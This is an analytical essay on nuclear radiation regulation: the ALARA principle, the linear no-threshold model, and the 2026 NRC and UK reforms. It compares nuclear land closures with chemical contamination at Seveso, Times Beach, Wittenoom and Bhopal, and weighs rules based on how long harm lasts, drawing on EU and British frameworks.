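The engineer Jack Devanney thinks the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" has made nuclear power needlessly expensive. According to *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*, a summary of Devanney's book on the subject, regulators in practice treat the cost of a precaution as reasonable if nuclear power stays roughly competitive with other sources. Suppose electricity from gas costs 7 cents a unit and a better reactor design cuts the cost of nuclear electricity to 5 cents. The regulator can then demand another 2 cents' worth of precautions,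 so the company gains nothing from the better design.

Devanney adds that regulators have little reason to stop tightening the rules. The NRC takes the blame if a plant it approved has an accident, but gets no credit for the electricity the plant produces. It also charges companies by the hour for reviewing their applications. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where construction started in 1968, auditors counted 23 changes that forced the builders to tear out or add a structure or component. The plant was supposed to cost $300 million and open in 1973, but it cost $1,700 million and opened in 1981. American consumer prices rose about 2.6-fold from 1968 to 1981, which explains some of the increase, but the cost still doubled in real terms.

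In one of the book's stories, a forklift at a laboratory in Idaho dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road, so workers dug a trench half a mile long to remove the contaminated surface. The contractor then repaved the road with local slag, which contained enough natural thorium to make it more radioactive than the material the workers had removed.

In a 2018 article for Project Syndicate, the Oxford physicist Wade Allison argued that governments adopted severe radiation rules in the 1950s to calm a public frightened by the nuclear arms race, and that the evidence did not require them. He cited the medical records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, which indicate only 550 to 850 extra cancer deaths over 50 years. He also blamed poor regulation and evacuation, rather than radiation, for about 1,600 deaths after the Fukushima accident.

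The linear no-threshold model does not by itself require companies to keep reducing radiation doses indefinitely. It implies that each person-rem does the same harm, however small the total dose already is. Since the first reductions are usually cheap and later ones expensive, a company that values avoiding a person-rem at $5,200 should stop when avoiding another would cost more than that. In 2021, when the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model, it similarly said that companies had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

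By 2026, however, the NRC had concluded that the principle did not work this way in practice. Companies could not tell when they had done enough and feared enforcement action, so they had come to use any available means of reducing a dose, whether or not it was worthwhile. Devanney's complaint therefore has official support, at least as a description of the industry's habits.

It is less clear how much the duty to lower doses contributes to high costs. If it were a main cause, removing it should save a great deal. The NRC estimates that its proposed changes would save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is little beside the billions it costs to build one large reactor. The estimate leaves out some benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more than owners of old ones. But the figure suggests that most of the expense Devanney describes has other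 causes, such as changes to pipes and cables meant to prevent accidents.

### The dispute over small doses

Critics also reject the linear no-threshold model itself. Cells repair damaged DNA, and Devanney argues that they do so reliably unless the damage comes too fast, much as the liver can handle one drink a night but not thirty at once. He cites Albert Stevens, whom American researchers injected with plutonium in the 1940s without his consent. Stevens received 64,000 mSv over about 20 years, perhaps ten times what would have killed him in a single dose, and died of heart failure at 79. Devanney also cites studies of people in parts of India, Iran and Brazil who live with high natural radiation and show little or no extra cancer. According to the book's summary, the researchers who did these studies did not always draw the same conclusions as Devanney.

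The effects of small doses are hard to study because ordinary cancer is so common. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv. The model predicts 5 extra deaths on top of the roughly 2,000 from solid cancers that would happen anyway. The total would typically vary by about 40 either way by chance, so nobody could detect the extra 5. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need about 2.5 million people for the predicted extra deaths to equal twice the typical chance variation. Differences in smoking and diet would still distort the result.

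Studies of nuclear workers partly avoid the problem, because the workers wore dosimeters and some built up larger doses over a career. The biggest, INWORKS, followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. In its 2023 results, the death rate from solid cancers rose by about 5% for every 100 mSv. If the normal risk of dying from these cancers is 20%, that adds one percentage point per 100 mSv, twice the conventional estimate. Among workers whose total dose was under 100 mSv, the increase per unit of dose was about twice as large as in the full group, although less certain.

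This counts against the idea that slow exposure is nearly harmless, since the workers received their doses over years. The researchers had no record of who smoked, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. A separate study of about 135,000 American nuclear power workers found no clear rise in solid cancers, so the evidence is mixed. It is consistent with a risk somewhat smaller or larger than the model predicts, but gives little support to a high threshold.

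The NRC reached much the same view in 2026, even though it was responding to a president who wanted the model reconsidered. It found no scientific consensus that a safe threshold exists, and cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv. That is hard to reconcile with a claim by Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech. He told E&E News, in *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), that there is "really no evidence" of harm at the current dose limits of 1 mSv a year for the public and 50 mSv for workers.

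If the conventional estimate is roughly right, the usual level for relocation isn't especially strict. A dose of 20 mSv in a year gives a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, ten times the yearly risk that HSE normally considers unacceptable for a member of the public. This comparison overstates the harm a little, because a cancer decades from now takes away fewer years of life than a fatal accident today. Still, anyone who wants people to stay at 20 mSv a year has to show either that the model greatly exaggerates the risk or that leaving does more harm than staying. The critics have a better case against keeping people out until the dose falls to 1 mSv a year. That dose carries a yearly risk of about one in 20,000, well inside the range where HSE would weigh the cost of reducing it.

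### The American reforms

President Trump adopted much of the critics' argument in an executive order of May 2025. He told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. A company that kept doses below a fixed limit would then have to do little more to reduce them.

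The NRC published its proposed radiation rule on 15 July 2026. The rule would be the most significant revision of these standards since 1991, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But the NRC did not make every change the order suggested. It kept a linear model because it could find no suitable replacement, and it rejected a pure pass-or-fail limit because science has not established the threshold such a limit would need. The proposed rule would replace the duty to keep lowering doses with a series of set levels. As doses approached the legal limit, a company would have to take more precautions, such as extra shielding or more careful planning of the work.

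*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, as saying that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The general limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let companies apply for higher limits for members of the public in particular cases, and let some workers exceed the annual limit if their average over several years stayed low enough. Pappas reports that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC confirmed the science behind the old principle while abandoning the principle. The objection is partly fair, but a regulator can accept that every dose carries some risk and still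 think that some risks are too small to be worth reducing.

The American Nuclear Society notes in *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that existing plants could keep their present programmes, and Nieh expects little change at them. The rule is late. An earlier NRC schedule set the final version for 23 November 2026, 18 months after the order. By September the date had moved to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. The NRC had not issued a final rule by the start of December.

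The Department of Energy's own regulations, which cover its reactors and those in its pilot programme, already no longer require doses to be continually lowered, according to the American Institute of Physics. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that makes it easier for a company to license a commercial reactor if the department has already authorised a demonstration version of the design. Later that month the NRC finished a rule intended to settle most contested licensing hearings within about a year.

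The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent advisory committee on reactor safety, which in 1980 discussed using lost farmland as a measure of risk. Nieh said the change would focus the committee on new and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, reports that the committee would no longer start general reviews without the commissioners' approval. This would make it harder for the committee to raise a question like lost land unless the commissioners were interested. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

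The NRC's radiation proposal mostly concerns doses from normal operation, and it would not change the level at which American guidelines call for relocation. The agency's plans for where companies may build reactors could matter more, because an accident near a city would displace far more people. It proposed new rules on licensing, oversight and siting on the same day as the radiation rule (*Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, Nuclear News, 2026).

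### The British review

In 2025 the UK government asked a taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the competition regulator, to review nuclear regulation. That November it made 47 recommendations. The taskforce blamed high costs on overlapping regulators and on a culture that rewarded caution and paperwork over results. It also criticised the undefined test of "gross disproportion", and in March 2026 the government responded by promising to define it in law.

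The review's examples went well beyond radiation. The best known was about £700 million of measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in Somerset. Fear of radiation does not explain those measures, so it cannot be the whole reason that rules are expensive. Regulators may be just as cautious about anything they could later be blamed for.

A legal definition would also make the value placed on land more important. Suppose the law let an operator refuse any measure that cost more than three times its benefit. An analyst who counted only deaths might put the benefit of a filter at £1 million, and the operator could refuse to pay more than £3 million for it. Counting lost homes and farms as well might raise the benefit to £10 million, and the operator would then have to pay up to £30 million. The current standard is vague, which leaves regulators some room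 to press for measures whose benefits are hard to price.

### Whether dread is a mistake or a value

The usual reply to the critics is that dread may reflect things people are right to care about. A motorist chooses to drive, while a family near a reactor may have had no say in where the company built it. Customers in a distant city may use most of the electricity, and people not yet born may inherit the contaminated ground. Two hazards that kill the same number of people can differ in all these ways, so someone who wants stricter rules for the less fair one has not necessarily misjudged the danger.

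Slovic and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The experts and the public scored nuclear power similarly on the nine characteristics. Both thought its risks involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but the experts, unlike the public, largely ignored this when they ranked hazards. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what should count as risk. But part of it was about facts, because the students and League members also expected a disastrous year to be far worse than a normal one. If they imagined hundreds of thousands of deaths from a single accident, Chernobyl has since shown that this was exaggerated.

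Researchers could separate mistaken fears from values by correcting people's beliefs and asking them again. If people learned what dose they would get in a contaminated district and what that dose was likely to do, and then stopped objecting to living there, their fear was mostly a mistake. If they understood the figures and still wanted a strict limit, they were probably expressing a value. Researchers could also describe pairs of accidents with the same number of deaths and vary one feature at a time, such as whether residents had agreed to the plant or how long the land stayed closed. People who care about fairness or later generations should respond to those features in the same way whether the contamination came from a reactor or a chemical works. If people wanted special treatment only when the word "radiation" appeared, that would look like a bias.

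Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, supplies about half of the average person's radiation dose in Britain, yet few householders test for it. This seems inconsistent with fearing the much smaller doses from power stations, but people who object mainly to a lack of consent could defend both attitudes, because nobody imposed the radon on them. A better test would compare people's reactions to natural radon with their reactions to the same dose from an industrial site.

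Asking people for their consent does seem to matter. In 2000 the Finnish municipality of Eurajoki, which had a legal right to refuse, agreed to accept a permanent store for the country's used nuclear fuel. It already had the Olkiluoto reactors, so its residents were used to the industry and benefited from its jobs and taxes. A town without reactors might well have refused. Lowering the dose limit again does little for people whose main concern is consent, and a veto or a share of the income would do more. Those measures would not help later generations, who can neither vote nor collect compensation, but a limit on how much caesium a reactor may release protects them directly.

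## The view that rules should follow how long the harm lasts, whatever the industry

Dioxins, asbestos and mercury stay in the ground for decades or longer, as caesium does, and could also burden later generations. Factories and mines handle them or produce them by mistake. Some people therefore think regulators are wrong to separate nuclear accidents from "ordinary" ones. They would base the rules on how long the harm lasts and how much land it affects, whatever the industry. Some chemical works would then face the same demands as a reactor, while a rule about land would hardly affect a laboratory that handles only short-lived iodine-131.

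### Seveso and Times Beach

On 10 July 1976 a safety disc burst on a reaction vessel at the Icmesa chemical works near Milan. A dense white cloud escaped for about twenty minutes, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. The works made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and weedkillers. The reaction had overheated and formed TCDD, the most toxic of the dioxins, which the wind carried over the town of Seveso.

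The cloud killed nobody at the time. In *Il bosco della memoria*, Santella (2026) reports that 193 people developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, and that thousands of animals died or were slaughtered. The authorities measured the dioxin in the soil and divided the district into three zones. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives the threshold and population for each zone.

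| Zone | Dioxin per square metre of soil | Residents | Area | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 50 micrograms | 736 | 87 hectares | Everyone had to leave |
| B | 5 to 50 micrograms | 4,700 | 269 hectares | No farming or gardening |
| R | Under 5 micrograms | 31,800 | 1,430 hectares | No farming or gardening |

The part that everyone had to leave was smaller than one square kilometre (100 hectares). Most of its residents went home after workers had cleaned the less contaminated streets. Time later reported that 285 people were still shut out, and put the cost of the clean-up at $32 million. In the worst part, workers demolished the houses and scraped off 25 cm of soil. The regional government wanted to burn the waste, but buried it in two large basins on the site because local people feared more pollution.

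The site is now a public park with an oak wood, and the dioxin is still underneath. *Anniversario Icmesa, l'allarme di Legambiente* (Pederzoli, 2026) reports that environmentalists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the accident by demanding guarantees about a motorway due to cut into the wood.

Times Beach, a Missouri town of about 2,000 people, lost its land to the same chemical without any accident. In the early 1970s a contractor named Russell Bliss sprayed waste oil on its unpaved roads to keep the dust down. He had mixed the oil with residues from a factory that, like Icmesa, made trichlorophenol. In late 1982 government scientists found dioxin in the roads at over 100 times the one part per billion that federal health officials considered safe for homes. A flood then covered the town. In February 1983 the federal government offered to buy every property, and the residents left for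 good.

In 1996 and 1997, an incinerator at Times Beach, Missouri, burned about 265,000 tons of contaminated soil from there and 26 other places in the state. The site, roughly two square kilometres, reopened in 1999 as a state park, and nobody lives there.

### Wittenoom and Bhopal

Wittenoom, in the north of Western Australia, supplied workers to a mine that produced blue asbestos until 1966. The mine left about three million tonnes of waste rock and fibre in the surrounding gorges, and people spread the waste on roads, yards and playgrounds. About 20,000 people lived or worked there, and more than 2,000 of them are thought to have died of diseases caused by asbestos.

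The state government began winding down the town of Wittenoom in 1978. It removed Wittenoom's legal status as a town in 2007, passed a law in 2022 to force out the last owners, and demolished the remaining buildings the next year. It manages 468 square km as contaminated, much of it the traditional land of the Banjima people. Asbestos fibres are a mineral and don't decay, so the ground will become safe only if somebody buries or removes the waste.

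On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people. The factory was owned by an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide. The gas dispersed and left the land habitable. Most of the lasting contamination came from the factory's ordinary operation, during which the company dumped waste in pits and leaking ponds for years. DW reports that tests of groundwater near the site have found chemicals that cause cancer and birth defects, at 50 times the safe level.

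The waste stored at the factory stayed there for four decades. In January 2025, after a court order, contractors took 337 tonnes of it to an incinerator at Pithampur, in the same state. They burned 30 tonnes in trials and the other 307 tonnes between 5 May and the end of June (The Week, *All 337 tons of waste of Union Carbide factory burnt to ashes*, 2025). They also burned 19 tonnes of contaminated soil and some packaging. The operators had mixed in lime and other materials, so the burning left about 900 tonnes of ash, two and a half times the weight of the original material (The Week, *Bhopal gas Months after incineration of Union Carbide toxic waste*, 2025).

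The ash is still in storage, and a court is examining how much mercury it contains. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* reported the case as pending on 2 December 2026. The soil and groundwater around the factory are a bigger problem, since burning the stored waste did not clean them. Malviya's *Bhopal gas tragedy* reports that survivors' groups cite studies that suggest contamination across at least 40 square km, and want an independent assessment before the state builds a memorial on the site. They also want the state to cancel the contract it has awarded for an assessment because they consider the firm unqualified, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Survivors Demand Cancellation Of Toxic Contamination Assessment Tender*. People still live in the surrounding district, which nobody has closed.

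These cases show that other industries can make land unusable for as long as a reactor can. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because an accident closed the land only at Seveso. Routine waste disposal contaminated Wittenoom and Bhopal, and one contractor's disposal method contaminated Times Beach. A limit on the frequency of accidents would not have prevented the contamination at any of these three sites. Rules based on how long the harm lasts would therefore also need to cover everyday releases.

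### Long-term damage in the Seveso III directive

The Seveso accident led to a European law on industrial accidents in 1982. The current version, known as Seveso III, is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). It covers about 11,000 EU plants, according to the Council of the European Union.

Under the directive, a government has to report an accident to the European Commission if the harm meets any of several thresholds. One death is enough, as is "permanent or long-term damage" to 10 hectares of ordinary land, including farmland, or to half a hectare of legally protected habitat. An evacuation lasting more than two hours counts if the number of people multiplied by the hours they are away is at least 500, as when 100 people are moved for five hours.

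Damage to land can therefore make an accident reportable even if nobody is hurt. Ten hectares is also a small area. In the Finnish simulation of a 100 TBq release, the amount that several nuclear regulators use as a limit, people would receive over 1 mSv a year from the ground across an area 80 times larger. But governments use the directive's threshold only to determine which accidents to report afterwards. The directive doesn't specify how rare such accidents must be, or how many years count as long-term.

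The directive also leaves out some of the industries whose accidents have closed land. It excludes the hazards of ionising radiation, which have their own European law, as well as landfills and most mining. The EU narrowed the exclusion for mines in 2003, after several accidents. In one, in April 1998, a dam holding mine waste failed at Aznalcóllar in southern Spain, releasing sludge containing arsenic, lead and zinc over about 45 square km of river plain. No one had to leave home, but the regional government bought the affected farmland and permanently stopped food from being grown there.

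### The British table of severity and recovery time

British regulators go further and also consider how often long-lasting damage could occur. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, an operator must consider any "major accident to the environment". CDOIF, a forum of companies, unions and regulators, explains how to judge the risk of one in *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*. Operators may use another method, but Nicholls and Ritchie (2018) say in *Addressing the Challenges of Applying the CDOIF Guideline for Environmental Risk Tolerability* that regulators prefer this one. Britain's rules for military explosives similarly take into account recovery time, area and severity, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA03. OME Part 4 (JSP 498)* (2020).

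The operator first identifies what a release could damage, such as a river, an aquifer or a field. Damage to ordinary land counts as major only if it affects at least 10 hectares and the land takes more than three years to recover, or more than two growing seasons if it is farmland. The operator then uses the area and recovery time together to find the highest tolerable frequency.

| Ordinary land affected | Recovers in 3 to 20 years | Recovers in 20 to 50 years | Takes over 50 years |
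|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 hectares | One in 100 a year | One in 1,000 a year | One in 10,000 a year |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | One in 1,000 a year | One in 10,000 a year | One in 100,000 a year |
| Over 1,000 hectares | One in 10,000 a year | One in 100,000 a year | One in 100,000 a year |

A risk above the figure in the table is intolerable, and one below a hundredth of that figure is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as with risks to life.

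Suppose the worst credible release from a pesticide works would stop farmers growing crops on 300 hectares, and the soil would take 30 years to recover if nobody cleaned it. The table sets a limit of one such release in 10,000 years, and the risk is broadly acceptable if the chance of a release is below one in a million a year.

The limit applies to the whole works, so the operator adds up every way in which the release might happen. Say that, without any protective equipment, a runaway reaction would cause it once in 2,000 years and a warehouse fire once in 5,000. The total is

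1/2,000 + 1/5,000 = 7 in 10,000 a year,

which is seven times too high. The operator could send the reactor's vent into a catch tank that works 49 times out of 50, and fit sprinklers that stop nine fires out of ten before they cause a release. The total falls to

1/100,000 + 1/50,000 = 3 in 100,000 a year.

This is now within the limit but not broadly acceptable, so the operator must fit further equipment unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

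The limit depends on how the land would recover naturally. Otherwise, an operator could claim a looser limit by promising to dig up the soil afterwards. Once the limit is set, however, the operator may count the effect of a clean-up when estimating the remaining risk.

The table gives more weight to duration than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. An accident that affects ten times as much land usually has to be ten times rarer, as a regulator who cared only about expected harm would want. But when the recovery time rises from just over 20 years to just over 50, the limit for most sizes of accident also becomes ten times stricter, even though the closure is only two and a half times as long. At a 3% discount rate, losing land for 50 years costs only 1.7 times as much as losing it for 20. CDOIF bases the durations on expert judgement and other legal requirements, and does not derive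 the extra weight from a theory. The extra weight may reflect the view that a loss is different in kind when most residents will never see it repaired.

The table sets the same limit for very large accidents, one in 100,000 a year, whether they close 11 square km for 25 years or 3,000 square km for three centuries. That is ten times looser than Canada's limit for a large release from a reactor. If the table continued in the same steps, an accident that closed more than 1,000 square km for over 50 years would have to be rarer than one in 100 million a year. That limit would be even harder to verify than the nuclear ones. CDOIF checked its limits against ten years of British accident data, which provide little evidence about accidents expected once in 100,000 years.

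A nuclear site in Britain can fall under both systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation helps enforce the accident regulations for chemicals stored there, so an operator may use CDOIF's table for a tank of solvent. The regulations exclude harm from radiation, so the operator does not use the table for caesium in the next building. Supporters of rules based on duration would say that history is not a good enough reason for this division.

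### When persistence is enough without proof of toxicity

European chemicals law comes closest to treating duration as a harm in itself. The main regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and lets the EU identify "substances of very high concern". Most are listed because they cause cancer, damage fertility or have some other known effect. But a substance also qualifies, without any proof that it is toxic, if it breaks down very slowly and builds up in living things ("very persistent and very bioaccumulative").

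The EU classes a substance as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) if it meets the lower thresholds below and a test for toxicity. The EU does not apply the toxicity test to substances that meet the higher thresholds.

| Property | PBT, which also requires toxicity | Very persistent and very bioaccumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
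| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Concentration in aquatic animals compared with the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |

One half-life above the threshold, in water, soil or sediment, is enough to show persistence.

Companies that sell products containing such a substance must tell their business customers. The EU can then ban its use except by companies with a special authorisation. For most toxic substances, a company can get one by showing that it keeps exposure below a safe level. Under the law, no level of exposure to a very persistent and very bioaccumulative substance counts as safe, so a company must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Musk xylene, a synthetic perfume ingredient, was one of the first substances listed on these grounds, in 2008, and the EU banned its unauthorised use from 2014.

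The argument for the rule starts from how a pollutant accumulates. If companies release a steady amount each year, the quantity in the environment rises until as much breaks down as enters. That level is

yearly release × half-life / ln 2.

If companies release one tonne of a substance each year, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at about 0.7 tonnes if its half-life is 180 days, and about 43 tonnes if its half-life is 30 years. Suppose scientists discover after 20 years that the substance is harmful, and companies stop releasing it at once. With the shorter half-life, most of it disappears within a year. With the longer one, 16 tonnes have built up by then, and 8 tonnes will remain 30 years later.

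Ian Cousins, an environmental chemist, and colleagues made this case in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (2019). They argued that toxicity tests cover only the effects scientists think to look for, and that the longer a chemical accumulates, the more likely it is to reach a harmful level. CFC gases are the best example. Manufacturers valued them in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and hardly toxic. In 1974, after more than 40 years of use, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Their stability had allowed them to last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere.

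Quasi-option value applies much better to chemical releases than to reactor accidents, because a company releases a chemical deliberately and could wait or use a substitute until more is known.

The EU's rule would not have prevented most of the contamination described above. Caesium-137 has a half-life about 60 times the threshold for soil, but REACH excludes radioactive substances. The criteria for persistence apply only to organic chemicals, so they leave out asbestos and mercury, which Europe restricts because they are toxic. Dioxin would easily meet the criteria, but at Seveso it was a by-product that nobody meant to sell. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, requires governments to reduce such by-products. Before the treaty's parties add a new substance, they look for evidence that it harms people or the environment, as well as evidence that it persists.

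### The German council's separate scores

In its report for 1998, *Strategies for Managing Global Environmental Risks*, the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, proposed a way to compare risks from any source. Its members included Ortwin Renn, who had helped to develop the theory of social amplification. The council thought that probability and the extent of damage left out too much, so it scored several other properties separately:

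- how certain the estimates of probability and damage are
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads
- persistence, or how long the damage lasts
- irreversibility, or whether people can restore what was there before
- delay between the cause and the damage
- how likely the risk is to provoke public conflict

Persistent damage is not always irreversible. Dioxin in a road can stay there for decades, but an incinerator can destroy it in minutes. A poison that breaks down quickly can also do irreversible damage if it drives a species extinct.

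The council then grouped risks into six classes, named after figures in Greek myth, and recommended a different policy for each. The Damocles class covers risks with a very low probability and enormous damage. The council put nuclear power in this class, together with large chemical works and dams. For this class, it advised reducing the size of the worst accident before trying to make accidents still rarer. Sweden reasoned similarly when it required filtered vents.

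The Pandora category covers widespread, persistent and irreversible risks whose effects are still uncertain. Persistent organic pollutants are the main example. For these risks, the council favoured finding substitutes and limiting releases, much as REACH does.

The scheme supports the claim that nuclear accidents should not be separated from other industrial accidents, since it puts reactors and chemical works in the same class. It gives less support to the idea that rules should depend on how long the harm lasts. The council put reactors in the Damocles class because their accidents are large and rare, even though caesium lasts for decades. It also gave no formula for combining the scores, so regulators must still use judgement when one risk scores worse on persistence and another scores worse on damage.

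### How chemical closures compare with nuclear ones

The chemical closures have mostly been much smaller than the nuclear ones. Seveso and Times Beach together displaced fewer than 3,000 people from about three square km, while the authorities moved roughly 350,000 people after Chernobyl. Wittenoom's contaminated area, at 468 square km, is comparable with some of the land closed around Fukushima, but few people lived there. Bhopal might have come closest in the number of people displaced if anyone had decided to empty the contaminated districts, although the estimate that they cover 40 square km comes from campaigners and nobody has settled how dangerous the whole area is.

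Chance explains some of this, since four cases are a small sample and a cloud like Seveso's could drift over a bigger city. But part of the reason is physical, because a gram of caesium-137 can close nearly 300 times as much land as a gram of dioxin. It takes about 44 g of dioxin to cover zone A evenly at its threshold of 50 micrograms per square metre, but only about 0.15 g of caesium-137 to cover the same area at 555 kBq per square metre, the level at which Ukraine's law required people to leave.

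Reactors also contain a lot of caesium-137. The 1,800 MW core on which Sweden based its limit holds about 31 kg, and Chernobyl released about 27 kg. One kilogram of dioxin, spread evenly at the zone A threshold, would cover 20 square km, while the 31 kg of caesium would cover 180,000 square km. Fallout is far too uneven for these figures to predict how much land an accident would contaminate, but they show why a reactor's worst case is so much larger than that of a single chemical works.

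The size of the contaminated area also affects how long it stays closed, because people can clean up a small area. Removing the top 25 cm of soil from all of Seveso's zone A would produce about 220,000 cubic metres, which a government can bury in a couple of large pits. Removing the same depth from 1,000 square km would produce 250 million cubic metres. Dioxin can last as long as caesium in deeper soil, yet most of Seveso's evacuees were home within a few years, and Times Beach reopened as a park after 16 years. A rule based only on the contaminant's half-life would not account for this difference.

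A rule based on the area and duration of the harm, whatever the industry, would still put reactors near the top because of what they could do to the land. Some mine-waste dams and chemical processes would rank not far below them. Small reactors that hold little caesium might be regulated less strictly than they are now.

Adding up every closure would change the comparison. Europe has millions of sites where past industry may have contaminated the ground, most of them no bigger than a factory yard or a filling station. Their combined area may be considerable, but a government can deal with them one at a time, and neighbours seldom have to move. Someone who thinks that emptying a whole district destroys a community as well as taking people's homes will consider one large closure worse than many small ones with the same total area, while someone who counts only hectares will consider them equal.

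### Whether a rule on duration catches too much

A rule based only on persistence would cover harmless materials such as glass, sand and gold, because nearly all inorganic materials last a long time. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, avoids this partly by excluding inorganic materials and partly by requiring that a substance also build up in living things. Even so, a chemical can stay in the environment for years without harming anything, and if it is restricted, companies may replace it with one that breaks down faster but is more poisonous when it leaks.

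The dispute over PFAS shows how much a rule based on persistence can cover. The bonds between carbon and fluorine in these synthetic chemicals are so strong that many never fully break down in nature. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 of them as a group, largely because of their persistence. Some are known to be harmful, while others are solid plastics used in medical implants and in equipment for making computer chips. Industry objected to treating them alike. The five countries replied that testing thousands of substances one by one would take far too long, and they offered temporary exemptions for uses that had no substitute. The exemptions are practical, but granting them means weighing the benefits of a use against its harm, which a rule based on persistence alone would avoid.

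Accident rules based on duration are less likely to be too strict, because they apply only when the contamination would do definite harm. Under the British method, the land must become unfit for crops, grazing or public access, or the contamination must pose a significant risk to health. Losing the use of ten hectares for just over three years is still a small loss compared with a reactor accident, but the limit on its likelihood is also lenient, at one in 100 a year. Companies with no credible way of causing that much damage can stop after a first screening.

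A harder problem is that the duration of the harm depends on a safety standard, as it does with radiation. In 1991 Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended evacuating Times Beach, said the evacuation had been unnecessary in hindsight, because dioxin was less dangerous than he had thought. Not all scientists agreed. In 2012 the EPA adopted a new estimate of dioxin's toxicity, which implied a screening level for soil around homes of about 50 parts per trillion, one twentieth of the old standard. The same street might need a long closure under the EPA's estimate but none under Houk's later view.

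Under the British table, if a stricter standard raised a field's recovery time from 15 years to 60, the tolerable frequency of the accident would fall a hundredfold, though neither the plant nor the chemical had changed. Nuclear regulators partly avoid this problem by setting their limit in terabecquerels, which don't depend on what dose people consider safe. A limit for chemical works in grams of dioxin or tonnes of mercury would have the same advantage. But regulators would have to choose a separate amount for each substance, and to choose it well they would need to estimate how much land that amount could close, and for how long.

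## What counts as safe: deaths, lost land or people displaced

The four views differ first over what to count. Critics who think fear drives the rules usually count deaths. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis add the money lost. People who want a limit on lost land, or rules based on duration, also consider how much land is closed and for how long. A plant can look very safe by one measure and rather poor by another.

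### Deaths per unit of electricity

A common way to compare energy sources is to divide the deaths each has caused by the electricity it has produced. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures below come from Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020).

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Air pollution and accidents, European plants |
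| Oil | 18.4 | Same |
| Gas | 2.8 | Same |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents, 1965 to 2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, 1990 to 2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, 1990 to 2013 |

The fossil-fuel figures come from a 2007 study in *The Lancet*. They are probably too low for the world, because many countries have dirtier plants than Europe and later research has found air pollution to be more harmful. Our World in Data says the true rates may be four to nine times higher, which would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh.

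For nuclear power, the calculation takes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima and divides them by all the nuclear electricity produced from 1965 to 2021:

2,747 / 96,876 = 0.03 deaths per TWh.

All but one of the Fukushima deaths came from the stress and disruption of evacuation. The Chernobyl count leaves out the deaths that the linear no-threshold model predicts among the many people who received small doses of radiation. In 2005, the World Health Organization suggested 4,000 such deaths, and other estimates have reached 60,000. Even 60,000 would raise the nuclear death rate only to 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

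The differences in death rates between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much. The figures are also becoming dated, since in May 2026 Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026) still gave figures for 2021.

The death rates leave out climate change and people who were displaced but survived. Chernobyl and Fukushima together kept roughly 500,000 people away from their homes for a year or more, or about five for every TWh of nuclear electricity. Counting them would still leave coal worse than nuclear power, since hardly anyone would choose 25 deaths per TWh over five relocations. Gas would also remain worse unless two relocations were about as bad as a death. But wind and solar kill about as few people as nuclear power does, and no accident at a wind or solar farm has emptied a district. Displacement therefore matters most when comparing energy sources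 that cause few deaths.

### The American safety goals of 1986

The NRC's safety goals also define safety in terms of risk to life and health. One broad goal is that nobody should bear significant additional risk because of a nuclear plant. The other is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

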